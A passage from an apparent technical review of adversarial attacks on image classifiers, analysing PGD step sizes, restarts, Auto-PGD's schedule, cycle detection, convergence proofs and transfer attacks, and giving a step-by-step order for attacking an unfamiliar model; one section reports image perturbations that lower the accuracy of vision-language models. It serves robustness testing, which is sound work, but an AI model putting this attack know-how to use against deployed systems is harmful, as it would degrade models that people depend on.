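| Setting | Reach | Share of the linear gain from a random start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α = ε/T | ε | 75% |
| One grey level, ε = 32, 36 steps | 1.125ε | 81% |
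| One grey level, ε = 8, 10 steps | 1.25ε | 86% |
| α = 0.01, ε = 0.3, 40 steps | 1.33ε | 89% |
| α = ε/4, 7 steps | 1.75ε | 98% |
| α = 2.5ε/T | 2.5ε | 100% |
| α = ε/4, 20 steps | 5ε | 100% |

The same arithmetic explains why an example in the documentation of *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attack code, uses a step larger than the budget. The attack takes a single step of 10/255 from a random start, with a budget of 8/255. This step brings 62.5% of the values to their limits, while a step equal to the budget would bring only half of them there.

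### What too small a step does

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, varied the step size and kept everything else fixed. They used two tabular datasets rather than images, one describing web addresses and the other network traffic, and rescaled every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small neural network labelled each record as harmless or malicious. The attack took ten steps at each of nine budgets from 0.033 to 0.30.

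The table shows the network-traffic results. The score is the network's accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Reach | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step of ε (FGSM) | ε | 0.713 |
| Ten steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| Ten steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| Ten steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| Ten steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| Ten steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

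PGD beat the one-step attack only with step sizes of 0.05 and above. Of the step sizes tested, 0.05 was the smallest that could cover a budget of 0.30 in ten steps. Ten steps of 0.01 move the attack at most 0.10 from its starting point, so if it starts from the original record, it produces the same altered records at ε = 0.30 as at ε = 0.10.

Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently. They describe 0.01 as the largest budget divided by the number of steps, but the largest budget is 0.30 and ten steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10. They also call the problem specific to rescaled tabular data, but the distance the steps can cover doesn't depend on the kind of data. Their advice to use ε/T at each budget fixes most of the problem, but it leaves no extra distance for steps that change direction.

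Steps that were far too large did little harm in this test. The largest step was three times the smallest budget and still gave the lowest score, probably because the network was tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. On deep image classifiers, oversized steps usually weaken the attack.

Image attacks have the same problem when a mask leaves few values free. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD on random subsets of the pixel values of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. With some standard step sizes, the change never grew to ε, so the real budget was well below the stated one. They derived a replacement by assuming that successive steps are as random as coin tosses, in which case the distance covered grows with √T instead of T:

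- under L2, α = 2ε/√T;
- under L∞, α = 2ε/(q√T), where q is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/d, and d is the number of values the attack may change.

The factor of 2 is a safety margin. For a full ImageNet image, d is 150,528 and q is about 4.36, so a 100-step attack uses α = 0.046ε. If the attack can change only 100 values, q falls to about 2.33 and α rises to 0.086ε. The 2.5ε/T rule gives α = 0.025ε in both cases.

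Godfrey and colleagues call the coin-toss assumption almost certainly false. The rule is also undemanding under L∞, because it only makes the pixel value that moves furthest reach ε. If the steps were random, a typical value in the ImageNet attack would end less than half of ε from its original level. Real gradients tend to keep the same sign for more steps in a row than random signs would, which is probably why the rule worked.

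Their main result was that, under L∞, attacks on random subsets succeeded about equally often whenever the product of ε and the share of free values was the same. A mask that frees a tenth of the values therefore needs roughly ten times the budget of an unmasked attack, and the step size has to grow with it. A step of 2/255 suits a budget of 8/255, but it takes at least 40 iterations to reach a limit of 80/255. A mask over carefully chosen pixels could do better than a random one.

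### How many steps

Reach sets the minimum number of steps. Beyond that minimum, more steps mean more fresh gradients, and the gain from them tends to shrink.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose internal state starts at random on every run. They used five restarts and averaged five gradients at each step, so the ten-step attack needed 250 gradient computations per image and the 100-step attack needed 2,500.

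| Steps | Robust accuracy, L∞ (ε = 8/255) | Robust accuracy, L2 (ε = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 79.80% | 82.32% |
| 20 | 77.90% | 82.28% |
| 50 | 76.51% | 82.26% |
| 100 | 76.10% | 82.11% |

Under L∞, the last doubling of steps lowered accuracy by only 0.41 points, yet 100 steps of PGD with five restarts still missed adversarial versions of more than five per cent of the test images. Those versions turned up when Habibi and colleagues crafted images on a separate, ordinary network and showed them to the classifier, whose accuracy fell to 70.59%. A flat curve suggests only that more steps of the same attack will not help much, and sometimes they do help. The patch attack of Rao and colleagues barely improved between 10 and 100 steps, then more than tripled its success by 1,000.

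### Random starts and restarts

A random start can lead the attack to a different peak of the loss. It also helps if the gradient at the original image is unusually small or misleading. If the attack is run only once, the drawback is that its steps must be able to cover a greater distance.

Each restart repeats the full attack, so five restarts of 100 steps take 500 gradient computations per image. A tester who only wants robust accuracy can drop each image as soon as one run makes the model misclassify it. If a model classifies 870 of 1,000 images correctly and the first run fails on 460 of them, four more runs on those 460 bring the total to at most 2,710 single-image runs instead of 4,350.

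Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five example images. The final images were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, but their losses were close together, with no outliers.

Restarts rarely find a much higher loss. They help mainly on images whose final losses lie close to the point where the prediction flips, so that some runs succeed and others fail. If a single run breaks an image 5% of the time, 20 independent runs break it 64% of the time, but if a single run succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, 20 runs succeed just 2% of the time.

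The tests on Mądry's MNIST model separate the effect of restarts from the effect of the number of steps. The table gives robust accuracy, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 steps | 93.2% (40) | 90.4% (800) |
| 100 steps | 91.8% (100) | 89.3% (2,000) |

Going from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and took 60 more gradient computations, while using 20 starts instead of one lowered it by 2.8 points and took 760 more. Some of the gain from extra steps probably came from letting pixels move farther, since 40 steps were too few to move every pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

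Croce and Hein report separate results for their adaptive attack, APGD, run once per image and with five restarts, using the cross-entropy loss and 100 iterations in both cases. On 16 of 25 CIFAR-10 defences with ε = 8/255, the five restarts lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. On the other nine, they lowered it by 0.8 to 3.9 points. On nine MNIST models, the drop was 0.3 to 1.9 points for eight and 6.7 points for the other. A large drop from five restarts means the result still depends heavily on chance, so more restarts, or a different loss, would probably lower robust accuracy further.

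### Auto-PGD, line by line

With Auto-PGD (APGD), the user sets only the number of iterations N. Croce and Hein designed it to explore the feasible set with long steps, then refine the best image found with shorter ones. Under L∞ it works as follows, where "project" means clipping to the feasible set.

```
η  = 2ε
x₁ = project(x₀ + η · sign(gradient at x₀))
best = x₀ or x₁, whichever has the higher loss

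for k = 1 to N − 1:
    z    = project(xₖ + η · sign(gradient at xₖ))
    xₖ₊₁ = project(xₖ + 0.75·(z − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))
    if loss(xₖ₊₁) > loss(best):
        best = xₖ₊₁
    if k is a checkpoint and (condition 1 or condition 2):
        η    = η / 2
        xₖ₊₁ = best

return best
```

A first step of 2ε is as wide as the whole budget, so from any starting point it takes every free value with a nonzero gradient to one of its limits.

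**Momentum.** The point z is where an ordinary PGD step would land. APGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. Suppose a pixel started at level 100 with a budget of 8 levels, and the last update moved it from 108 to 104. If the gradient is now negative, a step of 16 levels would take it to 88, which clipping raises to 92. APGD moves the pixel down by three quarters of the 12 levels between 104 and 92, plus a quarter of the previous 4-level move, so the new value is 104 − 9 − 1 = 94.

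**The best image.** APGD keeps the image with the highest loss. As in the basic loop, an implementation should also save any misclassified image.

**The checkpoints.** APGD considers halving the step only at certain iterations. As fractions of N, the first two checkpoints are p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and the rest follow from

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

Each interval between checkpoints is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total iterations, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

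**Condition 1.** Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Steps that keep overshooting trigger this condition.

**Condition 2.** APGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since. This covers a case that condition 1 misses. Suppose the loss repeatedly goes 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and back to 1.0. Exactly 75% of the steps raise the loss, so condition 1 does not apply, but the best loss stays at 1.3.

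When APGD halves the step size, it returns to the best image found so far and discards the later steps, because a smaller step can only search nearby. Between checkpoints it accepts every step, as PGD does, whether or not the step raises the loss. In the published algorithm, the next momentum term includes the jump back to the best image.

The table shows a 100-iteration run with ε = 8/255 and an initial step of 16 grey levels. The last column assumes that APGD halves the step at every checkpoint.

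| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises needed to avoid condition 1 | Step size afterwards, in grey levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625 |

The last checkpoint has no effect because the loop ends there. Momentum and steps shorter than a grey level move pixels by fractions of a grey level, so the result needs checking after rounding.

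APGD's checkpoints scale with the total number of iterations N, so the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. The longer run keeps its large steps until at least iteration 220, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Comparing two iteration budgets therefore requires a separate run from the beginning for each.

### APGD against a fixed step size

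Croce and Hein first compared APGD with PGD plus momentum on four models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and ran APGD for between 25 and 1,000 iterations. PGD's loss levelled off early, except at the smallest step sizes, where it rose for longer but ended no higher. APGD reached a higher loss for every number of iterations tested.

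They then extended the comparison to the 43 models they had used to test the loss functions. They compared APGD with the six fixed-step versions of PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. The table compares APGD's average robust accuracy with that of the best single version of PGD, which for all three losses was the one with momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | Models on which APGD matched or beat all six versions | Best single PGD version | APGD |
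| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The 32 models for cross-entropy include two ties. On 24 of the 30 outright wins, APGD's margin over the best version of PGD was half a point or less. But the test was a hard one, since matching the best of six versions by hand takes six times the computation. No single step size was safe everywhere, as five CIFAR-10 models attacked with plain PGD on cross-entropy show:

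| Defence | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε | APGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry's model | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| "Free" adversarial training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |

A step of 2ε is the worst choice on the first three defences but by far the best fixed step on the last two. On four of the five defences, APGD beats the best other column or comes within 0.1 points of it.

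On the fifth it loses by 6.8 points, its worst result. With cross-entropy it loses on 11 models in all, five of them by less than 0.1 points. On the other six it loses by 2.2 to 6.8 points, each time to plain PGD with a step of 2ε. Steps that long move every pixel from one limit to the other, and Croce and Hein compare the result to an informed random search. They suspect that these defences distort the loss so badly that following the gradient closely is worse than jumping around.

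Even the best step sizes gave weak attacks on those models, and changing the loss had a much larger effect than changing the step size. On the interpolation defence, the best step size left 62.52% of the images correctly classified, compared with 36.45% for the full AutoAttack ensemble.

APGD's lead on ordinary models is small, and researchers disputed it in 2025. APGD's clearest benefit is that the tester doesn't have to choose a step size and risk getting it wrong.

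### An order for the first run

For an L∞ attack on an unfamiliar model, the results above suggest this order:

1. Settle the loss first, using the margin loss or rescaled cross-entropy, because no step size can rescue a bad objective.
2. Run 20 steps of ε/4 from the original image. This is cheap, has a reach of 5ε and, at ε = 8/255, moves in whole grey levels. If a mask or a larger budget changes the settings, check that αT is still at least 2ε.
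3. Run 100 steps of ε/4 with momentum from a random start.
4. Run APGD for 100 iterations. Add one run of plain PGD with a step of 2ε, which costs the same and covers the models on which APGD did badly.
5. Double the number of iterations until robust accuracy stops falling, starting APGD afresh each time.
6. Spend the remaining computing time on the surviving images. One run for each of the most likely wrong classes usually comes first, and random restarts after that. On MNIST-like models, restarts deserve the larger share. If five of them lower robust accuracy by more than about a point, run more.

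## When the ascent converges and when it cycles

If doubling the number of iterations no longer lowers robust accuracy, the attack may have reached a peak of the loss or be jumping back and forth around one. A tester can tell these cases apart by checking the gradient at the final image and comparing the last few images of the run.

### A stationarity gap for the box

A concave loss has no separate lower peaks, so convergence means approaching the highest feasible loss. A deep network's loss is not concave in the image and can have many peaks of different heights. Nobody can check without a lot of computation whether an attack has found the highest one, but it is easier to check whether a small feasible change could still raise the loss. If the gradient shows no such change, the image is a stationary point.

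Whether the ascent has converged depends on how much of the gradient the pixels can still follow, not on the gradient's total size. The four-pixel attack described earlier ended at the best feasible image even though its gradient was still (−2, 1, 3, 5), because the mask had frozen one pixel and the others had reached their limits.

Let z be the current image and g the gradient there. Moving to another feasible image z′ changes the linearised loss by the sum of the products gᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ). As in the derivation of the sign step, this sum is largest when every free pixel with a positive gradient goes to hiᵢ and every free pixel with a negative gradient goes to loᵢ. The resulting gain is the stationarity gap:

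gap(z) = |g₁|·room₁ + |g₂|·room₂ + … + |gₙ|·roomₙ

Here roomᵢ is hiᵢ − zᵢ if gᵢ is positive and zᵢ − loᵢ if gᵢ is negative. A frozen pixel has no room, so it adds nothing to the gap. The gap is zero only if every free pixel has a zero gradient or is already at the limit its gradient points to. PGD already computes g, so computing the gap takes almost no extra computation.

The table follows the four-pixel attack, with its budget of 0.10 and constant gradient. The last column leaves out the valid pixel range.

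| | Gap | Gap from the norm budget alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| After step 1 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| After step 2 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 0.37 |

*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) introduced this measure to attacks as the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), taking the idea from a 1956 paper by Frank and Wolfe. It defines the gap for any feasible set. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) gives the formula for an L∞ budget, ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨z − x, g⟩, which equals the sum above when the budget is the only constraint. When the pixel range also applies, the formula's value can stay well above zero after the attack has finished, as the last column shows.

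The gap does not depend on the pixel scale, because going from [0, 1] to [0, 255] multiplies the room by 255 and divides the gradient by 255. It does depend on the scale of the loss, so a gap of 0.06 means little by itself. To compare images, a tester can divide each gap by the sum of |gᵢ|(hiᵢ − loᵢ), which is the gap when every pixel is at the wrong limit. The result is a share between 0 and 1.

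On a concave loss, no feasible image can have a loss more than gap(z) above the current one, because a concave function never rises above its tangent. Real networks don't have this guarantee, and a smaller gap need not mean a better attack. Take the earlier example of a single number δ between −1 and 1, with two wrong classes trailing by different amounts. At δ = 1 the gap is zero, but the model is still right, with a margin of −0.5. At δ = −0.9 the gap is 0.15, and the model is already wrong, with a margin of +0.35. The gap can even be zero at the original image, before the attack has started, if the model's gradient has rounded to zero there.

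Suppose a run starts from the original image and its steps add up to more than ε. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign throughout, the pixel ends at its limit and contributes nothing to the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* uses this argument for a single pixel, and it also holds for each pixel of a larger image. A nonzero gap at the end of the run therefore means that at least one pixel's gradient changed sign along the way.

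### Why most pixels end at a limit

If a pixel's gradient never changes sign within the feasible set, every step moves the pixel in the same direction until it reaches the edge of its allowed range. Most pixels therefore end up at an edge when the network's loss is nearly linear, as they do when it is exactly linear.

If a pixel's gradient starts at 1 and falls steadily by c for each unit the pixel moves, the pixel's best value is 1/c away from its starting point. That value lies inside a budget of 8/255 only if c is greater than about 32, but a c of 3.4 is enough for the MNIST budget of 0.3. Larger budgets, and patches that can use the whole pixel range, therefore leave more pixels with a best value inside the allowed range instead of at its edge. Sign steps of a fixed size usually can't land on such a value.

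### A cycle in one dimension

Take one pixel between 0 and 1, and let the loss be

f(x) = −(x − 0.33)²

which peaks at 0.33. The attack starts at 0 and takes sign steps of 0.1. The gradient is −2(x − 0.33), so it is positive below 0.33 and negative above it. The pixel climbs to 0.3, where the gradient is still positive, and moves on to 0.4. There the gradient is negative, so the next step returns to 0.3, and the attack alternates between these values for ever.

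The table compares this run with two alternatives. One uses the raw gradient multiplied by 0.25. The other uses sign steps but returns to the best point and halves α whenever a step fails to improve on the best loss so far.

| Step | Sign steps, α = 0.1 | Raw gradient × 0.25 | Sign steps with halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.289 | 0.3 |
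| 4 | 0.4 | 0.309 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.320 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.325 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.327 | 0.325 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.329 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.329 | 0.338 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.330 | 0.331 |

The raw gradient shrinks in proportion to the distance from the peak, so each step covers half the remaining distance. Halving α also converges, though less smoothly. The fixed sign step never gets closer to the peak than 0.03. An attack that returned its last image could finish at 0.4, where the loss is more than five times as far below its maximum as at 0.3.

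Raw gradients look better here only because a step size of 0.25 suits this loss. If we divide the loss by 1,000, the raw attack reaches just 0.0016 in ten steps, and if we multiply the loss by 5, it bounces between 0 and 0.825. The sign steps stay the same in both cases, which is a large practical advantage when gradient size varies from image to image.

Raw steps can also cycle. Many networks are piecewise linear, so a peak may be a sharp ridge where the gradient jumps from positive to negative without shrinking first. On f(x) = −|x − 0.33|, steps of 0.25 times the gradient go from 0 to 0.25, then alternate between 0.5 and 0.25. Halving the step works on both kinds of peak.

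Momentum spreads a cycle out but doesn't end it. If the one-pixel attack switches to APGD's momentum rule at 0.4 and α stays at 0.1, the pixel settles into a loop through roughly 0.263, 0.316, 0.404 and 0.351. The best of these points is half as far from the peak as 0.3 is. A similar effect may explain a result from Croce and Hein on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model. With very long steps of 2ε, adding momentum lowered robust accuracy from 46.46% to 44.99%. With steps of ε/4, it made almost no difference (44.83% against 44.81%).

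*Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the path of the sign steps approaches a smooth curve as the steps get shorter. Along this curve, the loss rises as fast as it can while no pixel moves faster than a fixed speed. There may be several such curves, and the theorem guarantees only that some sequence of shrinking step sizes leads to one of them. Cycles therefore come from taking finite steps, not from using the sign. Even a smooth climb can end at a local maximum where the loss is low.

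### Detecting a cycle

With a fixed step size, no momentum and a deterministic model, each image depends only on the one before it. If an image appears twice, the run will keep cycling through the same images. If the code has checked every image so far and none fooled the model, the run cannot succeed, and the program can stop it.

Doldo and colleagues made PGD faster by storing a fingerprint of each altered image and stopping when one recurs. To keep the work on the graphics processor, the fast version of their code computes the fingerprint as a single number, multiplying the image's changes by a fixed list of random numbers and adding up the results. Different images could in principle share the same number, which would stop a run too early.

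The attack ran for up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 against 12 defended models from RobustBench. Robust accuracy was the same with and without cycle detection on every model.

| Test set | Reduction in iterations, one figure per model | Distance from RobustBench's robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 42%, 90%, 91%, 91%, 92% | within 1 point on four of five models |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.7%, 1.7%, 96%, 96% | within 7 points |
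| CIFAR-10 | 46%, 95%, 96% | within 3 points |

The savings add to those from stopping as soon as an image fools the model. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries doesn't check for this and always runs every step. For images that PGD broke, the median number of steps needed was two or three on every model. Two or three steps of ε/4 from the original image can change a pixel by at most 3ε/4, so a typical vulnerable image fools the model before any pixel reaches the limit of ε. A few images needed far more steps.

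The two models with savings of 1.7% come from the same paper, and on most of their surviving images the attack ran for all 1,000 steps without repeating itself. Cycle detection adds a little time there without shortening the attack. In the worst case, the run took 2% longer than ordinary PGD.

On one CIFAR-10 example, the run settled into a cycle of two images, with a cosine similarity near 0.7 between successive sign vectors. Because the entries of these vectors are all +1 or −1, this means that 15% of the image's 3,072 values, or about 460, changed direction at every step. The other 85% were pushed the same way each time, and such a value can return to its starting point only if it is already at a limit. Most of the image was therefore at a limit, and shorter steps would help only the remaining values. This is probably why adapting the step size gains so little on ordinary models.

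Doldo and colleagues never saw a cycle in the interior of the budget, where no value is at its limit. They suspect that this is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies near its surface. With 3,072 values, only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the volume lie more than 1% away from every face. But a random point in the cube typically has only 1% of its values that close to a limit, compared with 85% in the example. The near-linearity of the loss explains the 85% much better.

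A cycle proves that one run is stuck, but the image may still not be robust. On CIFAR-100, the stronger RobustBench attacks broke up to 7% more of the test images than PGD did, so some runs that cycled or ran out of steps must have missed adversarial images. Doldo and colleagues also tried restarting from a new random point whenever a cycle appeared. With a limit of 500 steps per image, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR models.

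A repeated image proves that the ascent has converged or entered a cycle only if the next step depends on the image alone. With momentum, the code would have to compare the running total of gradients as well as the image. If the model is randomised, or a patch is optimised on a different picture each time, a repeated image does not prove either.

### Does fixed-step PGD beat APGD?

Doldo and colleagues also claim that PGD with a fixed step is often a stronger attack than APGD. They compared the two on the seven CIFAR models with ε = 8/255 and the cross-entropy loss, using five runs of 100 steps for APGD and a single run of up to 500 steps of size ε/4 for PGD. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

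| Model | APGD | PGD | Stronger attack, and by how much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 56.48% | 45.02% | PGD, 11.5 points |
| Improving_trades, CIFAR-100 | 51.01% | 40.30% | PGD, 10.7 points |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 38.46% | 38.93% | APGD, 0.5 points |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.41% | 48.19% | PGD, 0.2 points |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 62.02% | PGD, 7.3 points |
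| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 70.09% | 59.05% | PGD, 11.0 points |
| R18_ddpm, CIFAR-10 | 58.38% | 59.61% | APGD, 1.2 points |

PGD wins on five of the seven models, and on four of them by a wide margin. But Croce and Hein had already attacked one of these models, Carmon2019, with the same loss and budget.

| Attack on Carmon2019 | Croce and Hein, 2020 | Doldo and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, steps of ε/4 | 61.86% (5 runs of 100 steps) | 62.02% (1 run of 500 steps) |
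| APGD, 5 runs of 100 steps | 61.47% | 69.35% |
| APGD, 1 run of 100 steps | 61.74% | not reported |

The PGD figures agree to within 0.2 points, and both papers report 89.69% accuracy on unaltered images, so they almost certainly used the same model and test images. The APGD figures differ by nearly eight points, and a single APGD run in 2020 did better than five in 2025. Chance can't produce a gap that large over 10,000 images.

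The choice of loss can't explain it either. Doldo and colleagues report that switching to the DLR loss made only a marginal difference, whereas in 2020 APGD with DLR left this model at about 60.6%. The most likely cause is how the 2025 experiment connected APGD to the model. Doldo and colleagues describe their models as returning probabilities, but APGD's losses expect logits. If the code passed probabilities to APGD, the attack would have applied softmax twice and climbed a distorted loss. A budget or pixel range on the wrong scale could also have weakened the attack. Neither explanation is confirmed.

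The XCiT-L12 results also suggest a problem with the setup, because APGD was slightly ahead on the CIFAR-100 version of this network but 11 points behind on the CIFAR-10 version. The two "Improving" models are harder to judge because no earlier test of them is available for comparison. APGD may really fail on them, as it did on six models in the 2020 comparison, where plain PGD with very long steps clearly beat it.

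On the three models where the figures are close, the results range from PGD leading by 0.2 points to APGD leading by 1.2. This fits APGD's small lead in the 2020 comparison. The results behind the claim that fixed-step PGD often beats APGD are therefore either suspect or impossible to check.

Doldo and colleagues make a stronger case about computation. On R18_ddpm, PGD with cycle detection used 208,299 gradient computations on the surviving images, while APGD used 2,919,000. They also argue that the original 2020 comparison understated PGD's strength, since restarting after each cycle allows more starting points for the same computation. This is fair, but restarts gained them at most 0.34 points over a single run, and PGD already had five restarts in the 2020 comparison.

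### A sign step as a gradient step of varying size

The one-pixel cycle has a simple explanation in terms of ordinary gradient ascent. The sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, so a sign step changes pixel i by

α · sign(gᵢ) = (α / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ

PGD's sign step is a raw gradient step whose size, α/|gᵢ|, differs from pixel to pixel and from step to step. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (December 2025) rewrites PGD in this way. Tao, Dai and colleagues do the same in *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) and conclude that the step size behaves badly near a peak, where the gradient shrinks and α/|gᵢ| grows when it should fall.

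In the one-pixel example, the equivalent raw step size is 0.15 at the start, 0.22 at x = 0.1 and 0.38 at x = 0.2. At x = 0.3 it jumps to 1.67. On this loss, any raw step size above 1 moves the pixel further from the peak, so the error grows from 0.03 to 0.07. At x = 0.4 the step size is 0.71, and the error returns to 0.03.

Tao and colleagues propose a rule that never lets a pixel's step size grow. Leaving momentum aside, each pixel moves by

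α · gᵢ / (the largest |gᵢ| so far)

A pixel takes a full sign step when its gradient is the largest it has had, and a proportionally shorter one otherwise. On the one-pixel loss, this gives a raw step size of 0.15 throughout, and the pixel approaches the peak without cycling, reaching 0.321 after ten steps. The December 2025 paper uses a running average of past values instead of the largest.

The published algorithm replaces gᵢ in this rule with momentum. It also starts every pixel's step multiplier at 1 and only lowers it. Because the code first scales each gradient so that its absolute values add up to 1, almost every entry is tiny, and the multiplier would need to be in the thousands to produce a normal step. If the algorithm were run exactly as published, a ten-step attack on an image with 150,528 values would change the average value by less than a hundredth of a grey level. Tao and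 colleagues report success rates near 100% on the model they attacked directly, so their code presumably starts the multiplier much higher.

### What the convergence proof covers

Both papers prove that their methods converge. In the version by Tao and colleagues, the step size at step t is γ/√t, where γ is a constant, and the influence of momentum fades over time. After T steps, the average of all the images has a loss within a constant times 1/√T of the best feasible loss, so halving this error bound takes four times as many steps.

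The proof assumes that the loss is concave over the whole feasible set. Tao and colleagues defend this by noting that the set is small and that a successful adversarial image has a higher loss than the original. The higher loss does not establish concavity, because a convex loss can also rise between the two images. Cross-entropy is convex wherever the logits are linear in the image, so it can be concave there only if it is linear, and on a linear loss ordinary sign steps already reach the best corner without cycling. Assuming concavity also leaves out the main difficulty of attacking a network, which is that the ascent may end at a local maximum that is not the global one.

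The theorem also describes a slightly different attack from the one in the experiments. It covers the average of the successive images, while the algorithm returns the last one. It uses a step size that falls as γ/√t, while the experiments keep α constant. With constant α, the rule without momentum reduces to ordinary sign steps on a sharp ridge, where the gradient keeps its size and only changes sign, and it cycles as before. The falling step size would prevent this.

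The guarantee is also not useful for short runs. Its constant grows with the number of pixels, and one term contains 1/(1 − λ)², where λ controls how fast the momentum fades. The experiments use λ = 0.999, which makes that factor a million, and run the attack for ten steps.

### Failed optimisation or overfitting?

Some of Tao and colleagues' evidence against plain sign steps comes from transfer attacks, in which an attacker crafts an image on one model and uses it against another. They crafted images on ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255 and tested them on Inception-v3. The iterative sign attack without momentum fooled Inception-v3 on 37.1% of images after two iterations but on only 15.5% after 20. They attribute the fall to sign steps overshooting and oscillating.

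That does not fully explain the result, because the attack did not struggle on ResNet-50. In Tao and colleagues' main comparison, which used ten steps, it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images but transferred to Inception-v3 on 18.5%. AutoAttack, which searches much harder for images that fool the model it is given, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images and transferred on only 13.9%. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because the attack would exploit more and more details that belong to ResNet-50 alone. Tao and colleagues also call the problem overfitting in their supplement, after comparing the losses on the two kinds of model.

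The attack's step size is α = ε/T, so a two-step run moves pixels eight grey levels per step and a 20-step run moves them 0.8. If each point on the curve is a separate run with this setting, the longer runs overshoot less and follow ResNet-50's gradient more closely. They also change the image less, because a pixel that reverses direction can no longer reach the limit ε. Smaller changes may well transfer worse, which would explain part of the fall in transfer without any failure of the optimiser.

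Adding the decaying rule to a momentum attack raised transfer success on Inception-v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%. The new attack also used an α two to four times larger, so the decay may not account for all of the gain. In a separate test, transfer rose with α until it levelled off at about 47%.

Evidence about optimisation has to come from the model under attack. On ordinary image classifiers, every method succeeds almost every time, so success rates barely differ. In the December 2025 paper, success on the attacked ResNet-34 was 98.7% for PGD, 99.6% for APGD and 99.8% for a method that scales raw gradients by their history. Tao and colleagues provide a harder test, using models that answer questions about pictures. The decaying rule cut PrismVLM's accuracy from 56.9% to 22.8%, while the same momentum attack with plain sign steps cut it to 26.0%. On LLaVA-1.5, both attacks reduced accuracy to 20.9%.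 When the prompt also included text extracted from the picture, the decaying rule left accuracy lower than plain sign steps did, by 4.6 points on PrismVLM and 1.8 on LLaVA-1.5.

These gains are modest and again include the effect of a larger α. The attacks also increased a loss computed on the model's image-processing part, while the scores measure the final answers. A tester who can attack the model directly has no reason to stop early because the transfer rate falls with more iterations. An attacker who must rely on transfer should choose the number of steps by testing on a third model, since success on the crafting model is near 100% throughout.

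## Climbing without gradients

Hill climbing keeps a proposed change only if it raises the objective, so it needs the model's output but no gradient. Each run of the model on one image is a query, and papers measure these attacks by the number of queries they use because an outside attacker often pays for each one.

### The acceptance rule

```
z    = a starting image in the feasible set
best = objective(z)

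repeat until the queries run out:
    c = clip(a changed copy of z, lo, hi)
    if the model misclassifies c:
        return c
    if objective(c) > best:
        z = c
        best = objective(c)
```

Setting a pixel's lo and hi to its original value freezes it, as before. The objective never falls, so the run can't cycle through worse images as PGD can, but it can get stuck when no available proposal improves the current image.

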